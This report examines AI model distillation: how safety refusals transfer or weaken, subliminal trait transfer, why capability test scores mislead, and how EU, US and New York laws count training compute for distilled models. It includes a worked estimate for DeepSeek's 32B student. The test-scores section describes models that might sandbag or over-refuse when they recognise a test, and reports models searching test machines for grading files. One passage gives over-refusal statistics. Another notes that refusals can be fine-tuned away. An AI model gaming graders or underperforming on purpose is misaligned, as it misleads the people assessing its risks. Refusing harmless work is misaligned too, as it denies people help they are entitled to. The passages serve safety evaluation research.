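*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested DeepSeek's six distilled R1 models on risky questions in Chinese, using two measures of refusal. The students scored 59.4% and 50.7%, which was 1.3% and 4.9% lower than their base models. The teacher, R1, had scored about 67% on both measures, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). Although the students refused less than their base models, their share of harmful answers on this test also fell, to 3.1%.

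Such losses probably occur because a teacher working through an ordinary problem never shows what it would refuse to do. In *DART* (2026), a student learned to reason about when people's demographic differences matter but did not pick up the limits that kept its teacher's answers safe. The paper suggests that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge of a task while losing constraints that the text never spells out. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found, across several model families, that harmless training data can also weaken a student's existing refusals. Its experiments covered only general instruction-following and updated only a small set of added parameters, so the effect's size may differ in other settings.

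Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data doesn't reliably make the student safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a teacher's safe answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, became less safe. The paper suggests that distillation may have magnified small weaknesses in the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, which had complied with 3.1% of the jailbreaks. A more capable teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students were less safe than their teachers, and that the size of the gap didn't depend simply on the teacher's ability. It traced some of the unsafe answers to behaviors retained from the student's base model.

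Refusals that survive distillation may be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, whether DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that a student may copy the form of its teacher's deliberation but not all of its function.

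Distillation can also make a model more cautious. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. In one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the instruction-tuned models.

A developer can restore refusals with more training, but this sometimes makes the model refuse more harmless requests too. Extra safety training raised the two refusal scores of DeepSeek's students to 66.9% and 65.9%. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter student and found that they refused 36% and 41% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%. They also remained less reliable when a harmful aim became clear only by combining several pieces of a long text.

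Muse Glimmer shows that distillation can leave a model's safeguards largely intact. In Reflection AI's comparison, it refused 77.1% of high-risk biology requests, more than any other model, while answering at least 97.7% of harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, and none of the others refused more than 35.9%. Beam learned partly from a teacher trained specifically for safety. In Reflection AI's broader safety tests, distillation left Beam refusing about 4% fewer harmful requests than that teacher and about 10% more willing to answer harmless ones.

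Even if a student model refuses most harmful requests, someone with its weights can train it to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with its own model. Refusals can also be a poor guide to how dangerous a model's output is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test in which models' refusals poorly predicted the risk of the protein sequences they generated.

### Subliminal learning

So far, the data has had some visible connection to what the student learned. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception, which they called subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment, it has four steps:

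1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this generally works only when the teacher and the student share a base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the student starts with parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has parameters $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by approximately $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step toward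 the teacher's output, using squared error and a learning rate $\eta$, its parameters change by

$$\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, and it usually moves the student closer, even if the input is a list of numbers. The argument fails if the models have different base models, because their parameters then don't correspond in this way. It also covers only a single small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be in real training.

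In practice, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It appeared when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

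Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) also found that subliminal learning is usually absent when all the parameters are trained, but that LoRA, or penalties that keep the student close to its starting point, could make it strong. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes that LoRA is necessary. It used a more direct method than prompting to give the teacher its bias, and transferred traits, including preferences for whole phrases, more reliably without LoRA.

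Subliminal learning is less of a concern for small models distilled from larger ones, mainly because the student and teacher don't share a base model. A student with fewer parameters than its teacher can't have the same base, and DeepSeek's students started from Qwen and Llama models rather than DeepSeek's own. The concern is greater when a company distills between versions of one model, as Reflection AI did when it trained Beam and its teachers from the same pretrained checkpoint. The traits in these experiments are preferences, and none of the experiments shows a model learning to hack or do laboratory work from unrelated numbers.

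### When test scores mislead

Poor prompting makes a model look less capable than it is. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without its developer's recommended prompt. Formatting can also lower scores. In Reflection AI's tests, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the testers removed it because the scoring software would have counted those answers as missing. Meta tried several system prompts in each subject and reported the best result. This can make a score slightly too high, because one prompt may do best by chance, but underestimating a model's capabilities is a worse error in a safety test.

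Refusals also lower capability scores. The released gpt-oss-120b got zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, but the version without refusals beat the human experts. UK AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

A small inference budget, which limits how much a model may write or how often it may try, usually makes the score too low. In the capture-the-flag test by Mayoral-Vilches, each model had one attempt of at most five steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 29.2% of the tasks, well below the developer's own 30-billion-parameter model. The tight limit and unfamiliar software are more plausible explanations than a lack of skill. On one biology task that required software tools, Beam averaged 27.9% across its attempts but 51.6% when only the best of three counted.

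More computation doesn't help with everything. Wallace and colleagues' model did no better on biology questions when they had it answer each one many times and took the most common answer. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional capture-the-flag challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would be practical for someone searching for flaws offline, but much less so for someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

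Testers can respond by raising the budget until scores stop improving, but this is expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the British institute wants every cyber result read alongside the budget used to produce it. The institute allows 100 million tokens per attempt at its simulated network attack. At list prices, each attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a cheap open model can therefore afford many more attempts than a tester might think to allow.

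Tuning a model to public benchmarks makes its scores too high. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public software engineering test, not far below Claude Opus 4.8's 87%. On a test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus scored 61%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that biology scores can rise in the same way when test questions resemble the training data. Distillation makes this harder to detect, because a teacher model trained on the test questions can pass on the answers even if the questions never appear in the student's training data.

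Besides keeping questions private, testers can block access to the answers. When OpenAI tested a model's hacking ability with a web browser, it blocked websites that contained solutions. It also left out results for challenges that were in the model's training data.

A model that recognizes a test could make its scores wrong in either direction. It might underperform, which would make its dangerous abilities look weaker, or refuse more often than usual, which would make its safeguards look stronger. It might also find the grading instructions and score too high. Reflection AI read the models' reasoning and checked their commands during two biology tasks. Beam and Inkling 1T, another large open model, searched the test computer most actively for hidden instructions or grading files. Muse Glimmer searched once during the first task and sometimes guessed that the DNA sequences came from public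 examples. None of the searches found anything useful, and GLM-5.2 matched the best score on the first task with hardly any reasoning about grading.

There is little evidence on whether small student models deliberately hold back on tests. But they could pick up test-related habits from a teacher's reasoning traces, especially traces written during graded training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that Meta removed rewards and grader outputs from Muse Spark's saved attempts before training the student on them.

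Finally, a test of the released model can't measure what other people will add to it. Meta did no adversarial fine-tuning of CWM because it assumed that an attacker wouldn't be an expert in training language models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place and calls its misuse results a lower bound. OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself, which is the most thorough approach, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so an attacker could do better. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so their comparison may understate how capable those models could become.

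Their failure to improve gpt-oss-120b at hacking shows that even a thorough test can leave uncertainty. *CyberFactory* later used different data to nearly double a Qwen model's score on another hacking test.

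## Legal texts and accounting standards: how distillation is counted

Laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra safety work must first define it. The definition can matter a great deal for a student, because up to four kinds of computation lie behind one:

- pretraining the base model
- training the student on the teacher's outputs
- running the teacher to produce those outputs
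- training the teacher

The EU, California and New York all exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. A law New York enacted in December 2025 set a far lower compute threshold for some distilled models than for other models, but the state removed that provision three months later. Researchers have proposed stricter standards but disagree about how much of the teacher's compute a student's developer should count.

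### The EU's count

The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to a model's cumulative training compute. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, says this total covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. The recital lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples but doesn't mention distillation.

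The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide most of the detail. They don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Under paragraph 119, a provider (the company that puts a model on the market under its own name) should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities." The next three paragraphs cover particular cases.

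Paragraph 120 requires providers to count all the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including data they discarded. A provider that filters a teacher's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1's, must therefore count the rejected ones too. The paragraph makes no exception for answers from another company's closed model. The provider would have to estimate the compute for those, and the Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%.

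The guidelines don't discuss token probabilities, which are not synthetic data in the usual sense. The principle in paragraph 119 probably covers the compute used to run a teacher model to obtain these probabilities.

Under paragraph 121, a developer who builds a model from existing weights must count the compute used to train those weights. A student's total therefore includes the compute used to pretrain its base model, even if another company paid for it.

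Paragraph 122 lists what a provider may leave out, including evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models. A provider may also leave out generating publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. The list also includes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation," where "parent" means the teacher. This exclusion applies even if the teacher and the student are the same model, as when a model learns from its own outputs. In that case, the provider presumably still has to count the model's original training under paragraph 121, because the student continues from the same weights.

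The Commission gives no reason for leaving out teachers, and the exclusion fits poorly with paragraph 119, since a teacher's training contributes to what its student can do. Erben and colleagues, who belonged to a pool of experts that advised the Commission, offer one possible reason. They argue that it is exceptionally difficult to work out how much the compute put into an auxiliary model improves the data it produces for another model.

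The same teacher's training compute can therefore count in full or not at all, depending on how the student is made. If a company removes layers from a large model and trains what is left to imitate the original, the student inherits the teacher's weights, so paragraph 121 appears to add all the compute that trained them. If the company instead trains an unrelated base model on the teacher's outputs, paragraph 122 excludes the teacher's training compute.

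It is also uncertain whether the smaller model is legally separate from the larger one. In paragraph 23, the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a provider develops downstream of a single large pretraining run as one model. Muse Glimmer had its own pretraining run, so it is presumably separate from its teacher, Muse Spark. A trimmed-down version of a large model might not be separate, in which case it would keep the large model's classification however little compute its own training took.

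A developer may also be able to lower its compute count by publishing its training data. The exclusion for public synthetic data doesn't require that someone else published the data, or that it was public before training began. A company could release its teacher's traces alongside the student and argue that the compute used to generate them no longer counts.

### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

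Many student models start from another company's open model. That company remains responsible for the original model, so the Commission had to decide when a developer who modifies it also becomes a provider. Under paragraph 62, the developer becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Paragraph 63 adds what the Commission calls an indicative criterion, that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

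A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally considers a model that can produce language to be general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier meets the criterion by training on about a third as many tokens as the original developer used. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. A modifier would have to train it on more than 6 trillion tokens to meet the criterion. DeepSeek trained its student models on about 4.3 billion tokens, repeated two or three times.

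Counting the teacher's work in writing those tokens wouldn't close the gap, and the guidelines don't count it for this purpose unless the model has systemic risk. For other models, paragraph 118 limits training compute to computation "directly contributing to parameter updates." (The guidelines' own cross-references point to paragraph 115 for this definition, apparently because of a numbering error.)

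A company that distills by fine-tuning another company's model will therefore almost never meet the numerical criterion. If it isn't a provider, it has none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission could ignore that criterion and apply the underlying test, since DeepSeek's distillation clearly changed what the Qwen and Llama models could do. That seems unlikely, because the Commission's FAQ on the guidelines says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and presents the one-third figure as the test.

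When a modifier becomes a provider, its duties depend on whether the original model had systemic risk. If it did, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety duties. Otherwise, the modifier's documentation needs to cover only the modification and the new training data.

### Open release and designation

The AI Act exempts open models from some obligations, but only if they are below the systemic-risk level. Paragraphs 72 to 75 explain the exemption. The license must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A provider that meets these conditions doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. If the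 provider is outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there.

An exempt open-weight provider does not have to supply technical documentation, which would have described how it trained and tested the model, but it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For an exempt student model, that summary is therefore probably the only required document in which the teacher model might appear.

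The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, and the provider must then meet every duty that applies to a closed model of the same class.

The Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. This is the closest thing in EU law to a test of the student model's capabilities, but the standard is high. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models." In paragraph 38, the Commission says it expects this level to change as models improve.

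A small student model that trails the frontier by 6 to 12 months would probably not qualify on its capabilities, even if it could do everything that had worried regulators a year earlier. It might still qualify through its impact, for example if very many people used it. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider it once six months have passed.

### The April 2025 draft

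The Commission's position on teacher models caused some confusion before the guidelines were final. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites the Commission's draft as support for counting teacher models used in distillation. The draft doesn't clearly support this. It appeared in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened in April 2025 and doesn't mention distillation or teacher models.

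The final guidelines do not count the compute used to train a teacher model, though two passages could be read as including it. In one, the AI Office included activities "directly feeding into the training of the model," with synthetic data generation as the example. In the other, it included the compute used to train any existing models that a developer combined into a new one.

The draft contained a rule on modified models that the final version lacks. It applied to developers that modified a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer knew how much compute the original model had taken, and its own modification brought the total above 10²⁵, the AI Office would have presumed it to be the provider of a model with systemic risk. For example, if the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company added 2 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the draft would have covered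 the second company. Under the final criterion, that company isn't a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute.

The Commission can revise the guidelines at any time, and it says the list of exclusions in paragraph 122 may change as technology evolves. As of April 2026, its FAQ mentioned no revision. Under the guidelines' timetable, the Commission could begin fining providers on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply.

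### Federal and Californian rules

American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one, and have given much less detail about what counts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that Executive Order 14110, the federal order of 2023, didn't address distillation and left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define more precise technical conditions, but she had not done so when they wrote, and President Trump revoked the order soon afterward.

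California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. Another category, the "covered model derivative," included modified and unmodified copies of a covered model, as well as copies combined with other software.

Pistillo and Villalobos think this category could have included distilled models. That reading is doubtful for most student models, because every part of the definition starts from a copy of a covered model, and a Qwen model trained on R1's answers is not a copy of R1. Even on the broader reading, the bill would not have covered students whose teachers were below the threshold.

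An earlier version of SB 1047, from May 2024, came closer to a capability test. It would have covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to show "similar or greater performance" on benchmarks compared with a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The compute needed for coverage would have fallen as training methods improved, and a strong enough distilled model might have been covered. The legislature replaced this test with fixed numerical thresholds.

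Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

California's next law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents. The law returned to defining frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the training of a teacher model.

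### New York's distillation clause

New York went further than California with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The original act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model derived from such a model through knowledge distillation, if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

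The second definition made the student's legal status depend on its teacher. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations. At that price, $5 million would pay for roughly 7 × 10²⁴. A student could therefore have counted as a frontier model with less than a tenth of the compute that the law required for other models.

The clause still left out many students. R1 falls far below 10²⁶ operations, so its students would not have qualified however capable they were. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act's duties also applied only to large developers, defined as companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for their frontier models overall, including over $5 million on at least one of them. A small company that distilled a frontier model would therefore have had no duties under the act,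 while a leading laboratory's own smaller models could have been covered.

The original act imposed something close to a release threshold for the models it covered. It barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. An independent auditor had to check the developer's compliance every year.

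Hochul had signed the act on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended version dropped the distillation clause, the ban on risky deployment and the annual audit. A frontier model is now a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications." The heavier duties now apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

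Cooley attributes most of the changes to an effort to match California's law, and notes that the new definition copies SB 53 almost word for word. It reports that Hochul had raised concerns about the original act, but mentions no objection to the distillation clause. The clause may have been dropped simply because California's law had no equivalent.

The amended act gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including further reporting requirements. The office might use this power to ask developers of frontier models about their teacher or student models. It is less likely to be able to extend the law to students below 10²⁶ operations, because the legislature removed the provision that covered them.

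Federal law could override both states' laws. Cooley reported that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws while the federal government considered its own rules.

### Proposals for counting the teacher's outputs

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of major AI companies, published guidance on measuring training compute in 2024. Casper and colleagues describe it as a narrow standard. Developers count only the compute used to train the final model from start to finish, excluding discarded experiments, repeated calculations and anything obtained from open sources, and they may use reasonable estimates. Casper and colleagues object most to what they call the distillation loophole, which lets a developer train a model on a teacher's outputs without counting the compute used to train the teacher.

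Erben and colleagues used the Forum's guidance as a starting point and adapted it to the AI Act's cumulative compute. They count a computation if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

They count distillation differently depending on whether the teacher supplies probabilities or text. If it supplies "soft labels," the token probabilities in Hinton's method, the developer counts the compute for running the teacher but not for training it. If it generates reusable text, the developer counts only the compute for training the student on that text.

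They argue for leaving out synthetic text partly because a developer can store it and reuse it to train other models, just like text written by people. It is also hard to audit, because a regulator can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. One developer might generate 10 answers for each one it keeps, and another 100, so the same example could take very different amounts of compute to produce. They mention UltraFeedback, a public dataset that drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute.

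Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 weighs against their proposed exclusion, since it lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. The Commission followed the recital for private data and applied a similar exclusion only to public data.

The line between probabilities and text is also hard to justify by their own test. On-policy distillation clearly meets the test, because the teacher scores what the student has just written. But a fixed teacher reading ordinary web text gives the same probabilities whatever state the student is in. A developer can store these probabilities and reuse them, as Meta did when it recorded Muse Spark's logits for Muse Glimmer. Stored probabilities are hardly more specific to one student than reasoning traces are.

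The distinction would also give developers a reason to distill from text, the usual way to learn from a closed model. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the unsolved problems in their guidance.

To limit paperwork, they would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor computations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Their example is Tülu 405B, an open model with a later training stage that used pairs of better and worse answers. By their rules, this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training, yet it raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. They concede that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities with little compute, which limits how well compute can measure capability.

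Two of their other recommendations affect distilled models. They would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and rely on the Commission's power of designation to cover capable smaller ones. They also want regulators to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This is meant to catch companies that underreport compute, but it would also flag well-distilled students.

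### Proposals for counting the teacher itself

Casper and colleagues start from the opposite assumption and would count everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including data preparation, discarded work and training a teacher model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from R1. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 excludes the cost of training R1, so it greatly understates the cost of the whole project.

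They make an exception for open resources that a developer gets for free, because records of how these resources were made are often unreliable and because anyone can already use the resources without effort. The count for a distilled model therefore depends on who trains it. If DeepSeek trains a student on R1, it counts R1's training, but another company that does the same with the published weights counts only its own computation, including running R1.

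A developer could abuse the exception by publishing a teacher or a base model shortly before using it. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count a resource if the same developer released it within, say, six months before the new project began. They treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so partners can't avoid the rule by dividing the work.

Their standard is less clear about distilling from another company's closed model. A developer must count what it incurs through "activities, purchases, and partnerships," and must estimate the compute used to answer its queries. This seems to cover running the teacher but doesn't obviously cover training it, which the other company paid for. If it doesn't, their principles would close the distillation loophole when a company uses its own model as the teacher, but leave much of it open when the teacher belongs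 to another company.

They also propose separate thresholds for cost and compute. A developer who buys answers from a closed model may not know how much computation was used to produce them, but will have a bill that an auditor can check. Every developer would have to submit an itemized report explaining its estimates and exemptions. So that the rules don't discourage safety work, developers could leave out activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, if they can show that these don't also improve the model's capabilities.

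Pistillo and Villalobos would change who is covered instead of adding the teacher's compute to the student's. They propose two remedies:

- If the teacher exceeds the compute threshold, every student distilled from it falls under the same rules, whatever the student's own compute.
- If a developer uses distillation, the threshold for that model falls by the amount of compute that distillation saves. They put the saving at up to tenfold, which would lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ in the United States.

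The first remedy applies even if the developer never releases the teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a company could train a large "incognito" model, keep it private, and sell only a distilled version below the threshold. The remedy closely resembles New York's original clause but has no minimum cost. It would not cover models distilled from R1 or any other teacher that was itself below the threshold.

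The second remedy would cover some of those students, since it ignores the teacher's size. But it depends on a single figure for the compute saving, and the cases that Pistillo and Villalobos cite vary widely. In one experiment, the best students needed 60% less compute than ordinary models with the same performance. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA used a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The last two figures compare a student's compute with its teacher's, not with what an equally capable model would have needed without a teacher. Epoch AI later estimated that the saving for broad capabilities was severalfold, and probably less than tenfold.

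Pistillo and Villalobos expected either remedy to affect few companies. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organizations had trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and fewer than 40 had passed 10²⁴. They warned that the number of affected companies could grow considerably because distillation is inexpensive, noting that a team of six had developed Orca.

For ordinary fine-tuning, they suggest a limit of 15% of the original training compute, above which the United States should add the fine-tuning to the model's total. They derive it from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They regard a 2% reduction in loss as the smallest that is statistically detectable, and the extra compute it requires is

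$$0.98^{-1/0.15} - 1 \approx 14.4\%$$

This is less than half of the Commission's one-third criterion, but students like DeepSeek's would still fall far below this lower figure. The derivation assumes that new training data improves a model at the same rate as its original data, but a strong teacher's reasoning traces can improve a student much faster.

### The rules compared

The last column gives the level at which a student would come under each rule.

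| Rule or proposal | Status | Running the teacher | Training the teacher | Level for a student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as the European Commission interprets it | In force | Counted, unless the data is public | Not counted | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Not addressed | Not addressed | 10²⁶ operations |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
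| California's SB 53 | In force | Not mentioned in the definition | Not counted | 10²⁶ operations |
| RAISE Act, original version | Replaced in March 2026 | Not addressed | Student covered if the teacher is a frontier model | $5 million in compute |
| RAISE Act, amended version | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not mentioned in the definition | Not counted | 10²⁶ operations |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry guidance | Apparently not counted | Not counted | None proposed |
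| Erben and colleagues | Proposal | Counted for probabilities, not for reusable text | Not counted | 10²⁶ FLOP, or designation |
| Casper and colleagues | Proposal | Counted, unless the outputs were already public | Counted for a developer's own teacher, not for an open one; unclear for another company's closed model | None proposed |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, first remedy | Proposal | Not needed | Student covered if the teacher exceeds the threshold | Any amount of compute |
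| Pistillo and Villalobos, second remedy | Proposal | Not addressed | Not counted | 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU, 10²⁵ in the US |

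## A worked count: one distilled model under different rules

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a good test case because its developers have published most of the numbers a regulator would need. No rule now in force puts it above a threshold. Among the proposals, only a tenfold lower European threshold would cover it, and only if the count includes the compute another company used to train the base model.

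### The inputs

Nearly all the compute behind the student went into two other models: its base, Qwen2.5-32B, and its teacher, R1. The base model's card, from Qwen, lists 32.5 billion parameters, and the developers report a pretraining dataset of 18 trillion tokens. The usual shortcut gives

$$6 \times (3.25 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

About 1.5 billion of the parameters are embeddings, which link tokens to the numbers the model works with. Leaving them out lowers the result to 3.3 × 10²⁴. The token count is a larger source of uncertainty, because the 18 trillion figure is for the Qwen2.5 series as a whole, not this model.

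Fine-tuning added less than a thousandth of the base model's pretraining compute. The dataset described in *DeepSeek-R1* comes to 4.31 billion tokens, and training the student on it once takes about 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek made two or three passes, so the total is 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Qwen's models tokenize text differently from DeepSeek's, which could change this figure somewhat.

R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, generating 4.31 billion tokens took at least 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that the model's unusual attention mechanism, which processes earlier text, roughly doubles this compute when the text averages 4,000 tokens.

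DeepSeek also threw away wrong and unreadable answers. It doesn't report how many, but its hardware use allows an indirect estimate. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts that chip's peak speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and assumes that reinforcement learning, which mostly consists of running the model, achieves 5% to 20% of the peak. If the same range applies here, DeepSeek used 0.9 to 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate the data, which implies that it generated between 1.4 and 11 tokens for each one it kept.

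Epoch AI puts the teacher's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of that is the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, estimated at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the shortcut. The hardware usage supports the pretraining estimate, since the run took about 2.66 million H800 hours, which comes to between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 15% to 35% of the chip's low-precision peak speed.

The remainder, mostly reinforcement learning, looks too high. When Epoch AI made its estimate in early 2025, DeepSeek hadn't said how many answers R1-Zero generated for each update. Epoch AI used 65,536, from an earlier DeepSeek project, and warned that this was its biggest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek has since given the number as 512. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, compared with the 524 million that Epoch AI's figures imply. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length,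 R1-Zero would have generated only a tenth as many tokens as Epoch AI assumed.

DeepSeek's GPU-hours also suggest a lower total. The 142,000 hours used for R1-Zero and R1 amount to between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, or twice that if DeepSeek used faster low-precision arithmetic. R1's total would then be 3.3 to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with only a few percent used after pretraining, not the fifth that Erben and colleagues cite. The totals below still use 4 × 10²⁴ because the higher figure makes each rule more likely to cover the student.

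| Input | Estimate (FLOP) | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Tokens used for this particular model |
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | Two passes or three |
| Running the teacher, kept answers only | 3.2–6.4 × 10²⁰ | Cost of attention |
| Running the teacher, including discarded answers | 0.9–3.6 × 10²¹ | How efficiently the chips ran |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10²⁴ | Reinforcement learning, probably overestimated |

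### DeepSeek's student under each rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the cumulative count includes the compute used to train the base model, fine-tune it and run the teacher. Running the teacher counts because DeepSeek did not publish the traces. The total is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold. Fine-tuning and running the teacher together make up less than 0.2% of it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and the true figure would have to be almost three times this one to reach the threshold.

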